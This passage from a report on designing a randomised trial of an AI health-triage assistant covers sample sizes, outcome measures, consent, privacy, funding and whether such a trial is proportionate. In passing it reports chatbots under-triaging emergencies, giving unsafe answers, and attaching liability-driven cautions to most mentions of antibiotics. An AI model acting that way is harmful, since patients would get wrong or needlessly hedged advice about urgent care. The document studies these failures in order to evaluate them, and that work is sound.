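| Right decisions rise from 43% to 50% | 50% and 80% | 8,800 |
| Right decisions rise from 43% to 50% | 6.7% and 17.0%, as among the veterans | 75,000 |
| Serious harm falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 0% and 100% | 47,000 |
| Serious harm falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 50% and 80% | About half a million |

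If the team ignored the dilution and recruited 790 people per group for an encouragement trial, it would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the effect. It might then wrongly conclude that the assistant didn't help. *The distillation method* warns that developers of new health services can make this mistake when too few people take them up.

A 30-point difference in use may be optimistic. Besides the 17% in the Chinese hospital, only 1,656 of the 5,960 people Google randomised (28%) started the study. A link that arrives when someone is worried about a symptom might do better, but the team should measure this in a pilot before settling on 8,800.

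The calculations also make the favourable assumptions that each person is counted once and nobody is lost to follow-up. The 43% comes from invented cases and may be wrong for real ones, and the rise to 50% is a judgement about how much improvement would be worthwhile. If a fifth of participants missed the clinician's call, the team would need 11,000 per group instead of 8,800. If only one enrolled adult in four reported a suitable symptom during the trial, the team would have to enrol about 70,000 people to randomise 17,600. Phoning those 17,600 people for 15 minutes each would take 4,400 hours of clinicians' time.

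A health system the size of England's could feasibly run a trial to measure decisions. A trial to detect rare harms would need up to a million participants, so detecting them would have to rely on surveillance after release.

### What to measure

The main outcome is whether a participant's decision matches the clinician's judgement. Outcomes that are easier to measure could mislead, and user satisfaction is a poor substitute because patients' ratings of the conversations in Google's trial did not significantly correlate with clinicians' ratings.

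Intentions are also easy to measure, but people may not act on them. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial of 915 US adults who had never completed bowel cancer screening. The trial did not establish whether the people who became more willing to take a test later took one.

A tool can also make people more certain without making their decisions more accurate. Becker's Hospital Review's *Online triage tool reduces patient uncertainty about care needed, study shows* describes 158,083 encounters with Buoy, a symptom chatbot, in 2018. The share of patients unsure what level of care they needed fell from 34% before the chat to 21% after. Only an independent judgement can show whether the people who changed their minds were right to do so.

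An assistant could raise its overall accuracy by correctly advising many more people with colds to stay home, even if it also gave that advice to a few more people having heart attacks. The protocol should therefore set a limit in advance on any increase in under-triage, and an assistant that exceeds it should fail regardless of its overall accuracy.

Medical records could reveal unplanned effects. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot attached cautions to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95% of the time. They attribute this to developers' fear of liability. Care shifted in the same direction among patients offered the chatbot. Prescriptions fell from a baseline of 87%, and the share of visits that included a test rose 2.7 percentage points from 23%. These patients also reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow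 the doctor's advice, although the survey samples were small.

Some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary and others may have been needed, so it is unclear whether these patients were better off overall, and Chen and colleagues decline to say. In England, an assistant might similarly send more people to crowded clinics without changing the accuracy score, so the trial should count visits and their costs.

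### Consent, privacy and money

Google's participants gave consent electronically in the app, and the English trial could do the same. Enrolling people in advance also helps, since somebody with chest pain is unlikely to read a consent form carefully. Participants should be able to consent separately to sharing the conversation, the clinician's call and the medical record, because they may be happy to share one and not another. They will know whether the trial encouraged them to use the assistant, and some may make decisions more carefully when they know researchers are watching.

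The company would see the conversations, as it does with any user. It doesn't need to see the medical records or know which group a participant is in. The contract should bar it from training models on the trial's conversations. A university could hold the link between the conversations and the records. Software on the participant's phone could remove names before the researchers receive anything, as in the four-country study of donated conversations.

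The protocol checklist from Cruz Rivera and colleagues includes general items on who can access the final data, whether contracts limit the investigators' access, and who makes the final decision on publication. It also covers whether the data monitoring committee is independent of the sponsor and whether participants who are harmed will receive compensation. Developers have unusual power in a trial like this because they control the product, hold the usage logs and profit from a good result.

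The two recent trials show what company and university teams can each do. Everyone who wrote Google's paper worked for Google Research, and the company could keep its own model and instructions fixed for six months. Three clinicians who did not know the study's design rated the conversations, but the company still ran the trial and analysed the data. University economists ran the Chinese experiment. They had the hospital's records, but they tested a chatbot they had supplied to patients rather than whatever patients already used at home.

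A public funder could pay for the English trial, with developers contributing money and technical access but having no veto over the results. At £100 per randomised participant, which is only a guess, the encouragement trial would cost about £1.8 million, and a trial large enough to detect a halving of serious harm would cost around £100 million.

### Would such a trial be proportionate?

Commenting on the ChatGPT Health triage study, John Mafi, a primary care doctor at UCLA Health, said that before a company rolls out a tool for decisions that affect people's lives, "you need to rigorously test it in a controlled trial" (Latest News Todays, *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*). Adam Rodman, an internist and AI researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, puts more weight on the benefits. He thinks chatbots can help patients understand their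 health conditions, though people shouldn't rely on them in place of doctors (Advisory Board, 2026).

Search engines never faced such a trial, but a chatbot's single, polished answer can read like valid medical advice, as Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* points out. Symptom checkers are a closer comparison, and researchers have tested them in randomised trials. *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* reports one such trial among walk-in patients in several emergency departments.

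There is also good evidence that personal advice from AI persuades people. In the bowel cancer trial, a single AI message and a conversation with a chatbot each raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.5 for materials written by experts. For colonoscopy, neither did better than the experts' materials. The Chinese experiment is even stronger evidence, because the chatbot's advice changed the care patients received. An assistant with this much influence could do considerable good, but also harm if it is wrong.

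A fault in a popular chatbot can affect everyone who describes similar symptoms, while a doctor who misjudges asthma can mislead only their own patients. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a physician-led test of four chatbots on 222 questions, in which the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. Those models are now old, and an unsafe answer does not necessarily injure anyone. The developer may also be able to correct a fault for every user at once.

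Delay could also do harm. If an assistant raised the share of right decisions from 43% to 50%, keeping it from a million people with new symptoms would lead to 70,000 more wrong decisions. Releasing it would do the same damage if it lowered the share by as much. Nobody can tell which applies without measuring the effect, so the harm from delay is a weak argument against doing the research. It is a better argument against withholding every assistant until the research is finished. A trial of a chatbot that is already on the market would not delay people's access to it.

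Results may still be out of date by the time they are published. This matters more for a model's error rate than for findings about people, such as whether they mention the important symptom or follow good advice. A team could also test whether people make better decisions when an assistant asks more questions, and developers could apply that result to later models.

A more serious difficulty is that an affordable trial can measure common decisions but would probably be too small to detect the rare disasters that make people want a trial. A company could then advertise a good result as proof of safety. Requiring a trial before a chatbot may answer any health question would therefore be disproportionate, because it would block a great deal of harmless use and still leave rare harms undetected. Asking for a trial is much more reasonable when a company promotes its assistant for deciding how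 urgently to seek care.

For everything else, less demanding tests could provide much of the evidence. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with human users before release, starting with written scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only once the models succeed. They collected their data in less than eight weeks, and payments to the 1,298 participants came to about £2,900, not counting staff and other costs. An AI company could easily afford to run a similar study for every major model.

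Independent evaluators can test new versions even faster if they leave out the human users. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on the same mental health cases, presented as questions from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient, and collected 35,055 replies. Many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave lay users simpler, more hedged advice. The researchers plan to publish their materials as a "living audit", which others could rerun after each update to see whether the advice had changed.

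Staged release could provide the comparison with real users. Companies often give a new feature to a small group first, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Health. If a company chose that group by lottery from everyone who applied, it could compare them with the applicants still waiting, without delaying the release any further. Applicants would not be typical of the public, and those still waiting could use the ordinary chatbot, so the comparison would measure the value of the new feature, not of chatbots in general. But if hundreds of thousands of people applied and agreed to share their medical records, a company could begin to study harms too rare for most university teams to detect.
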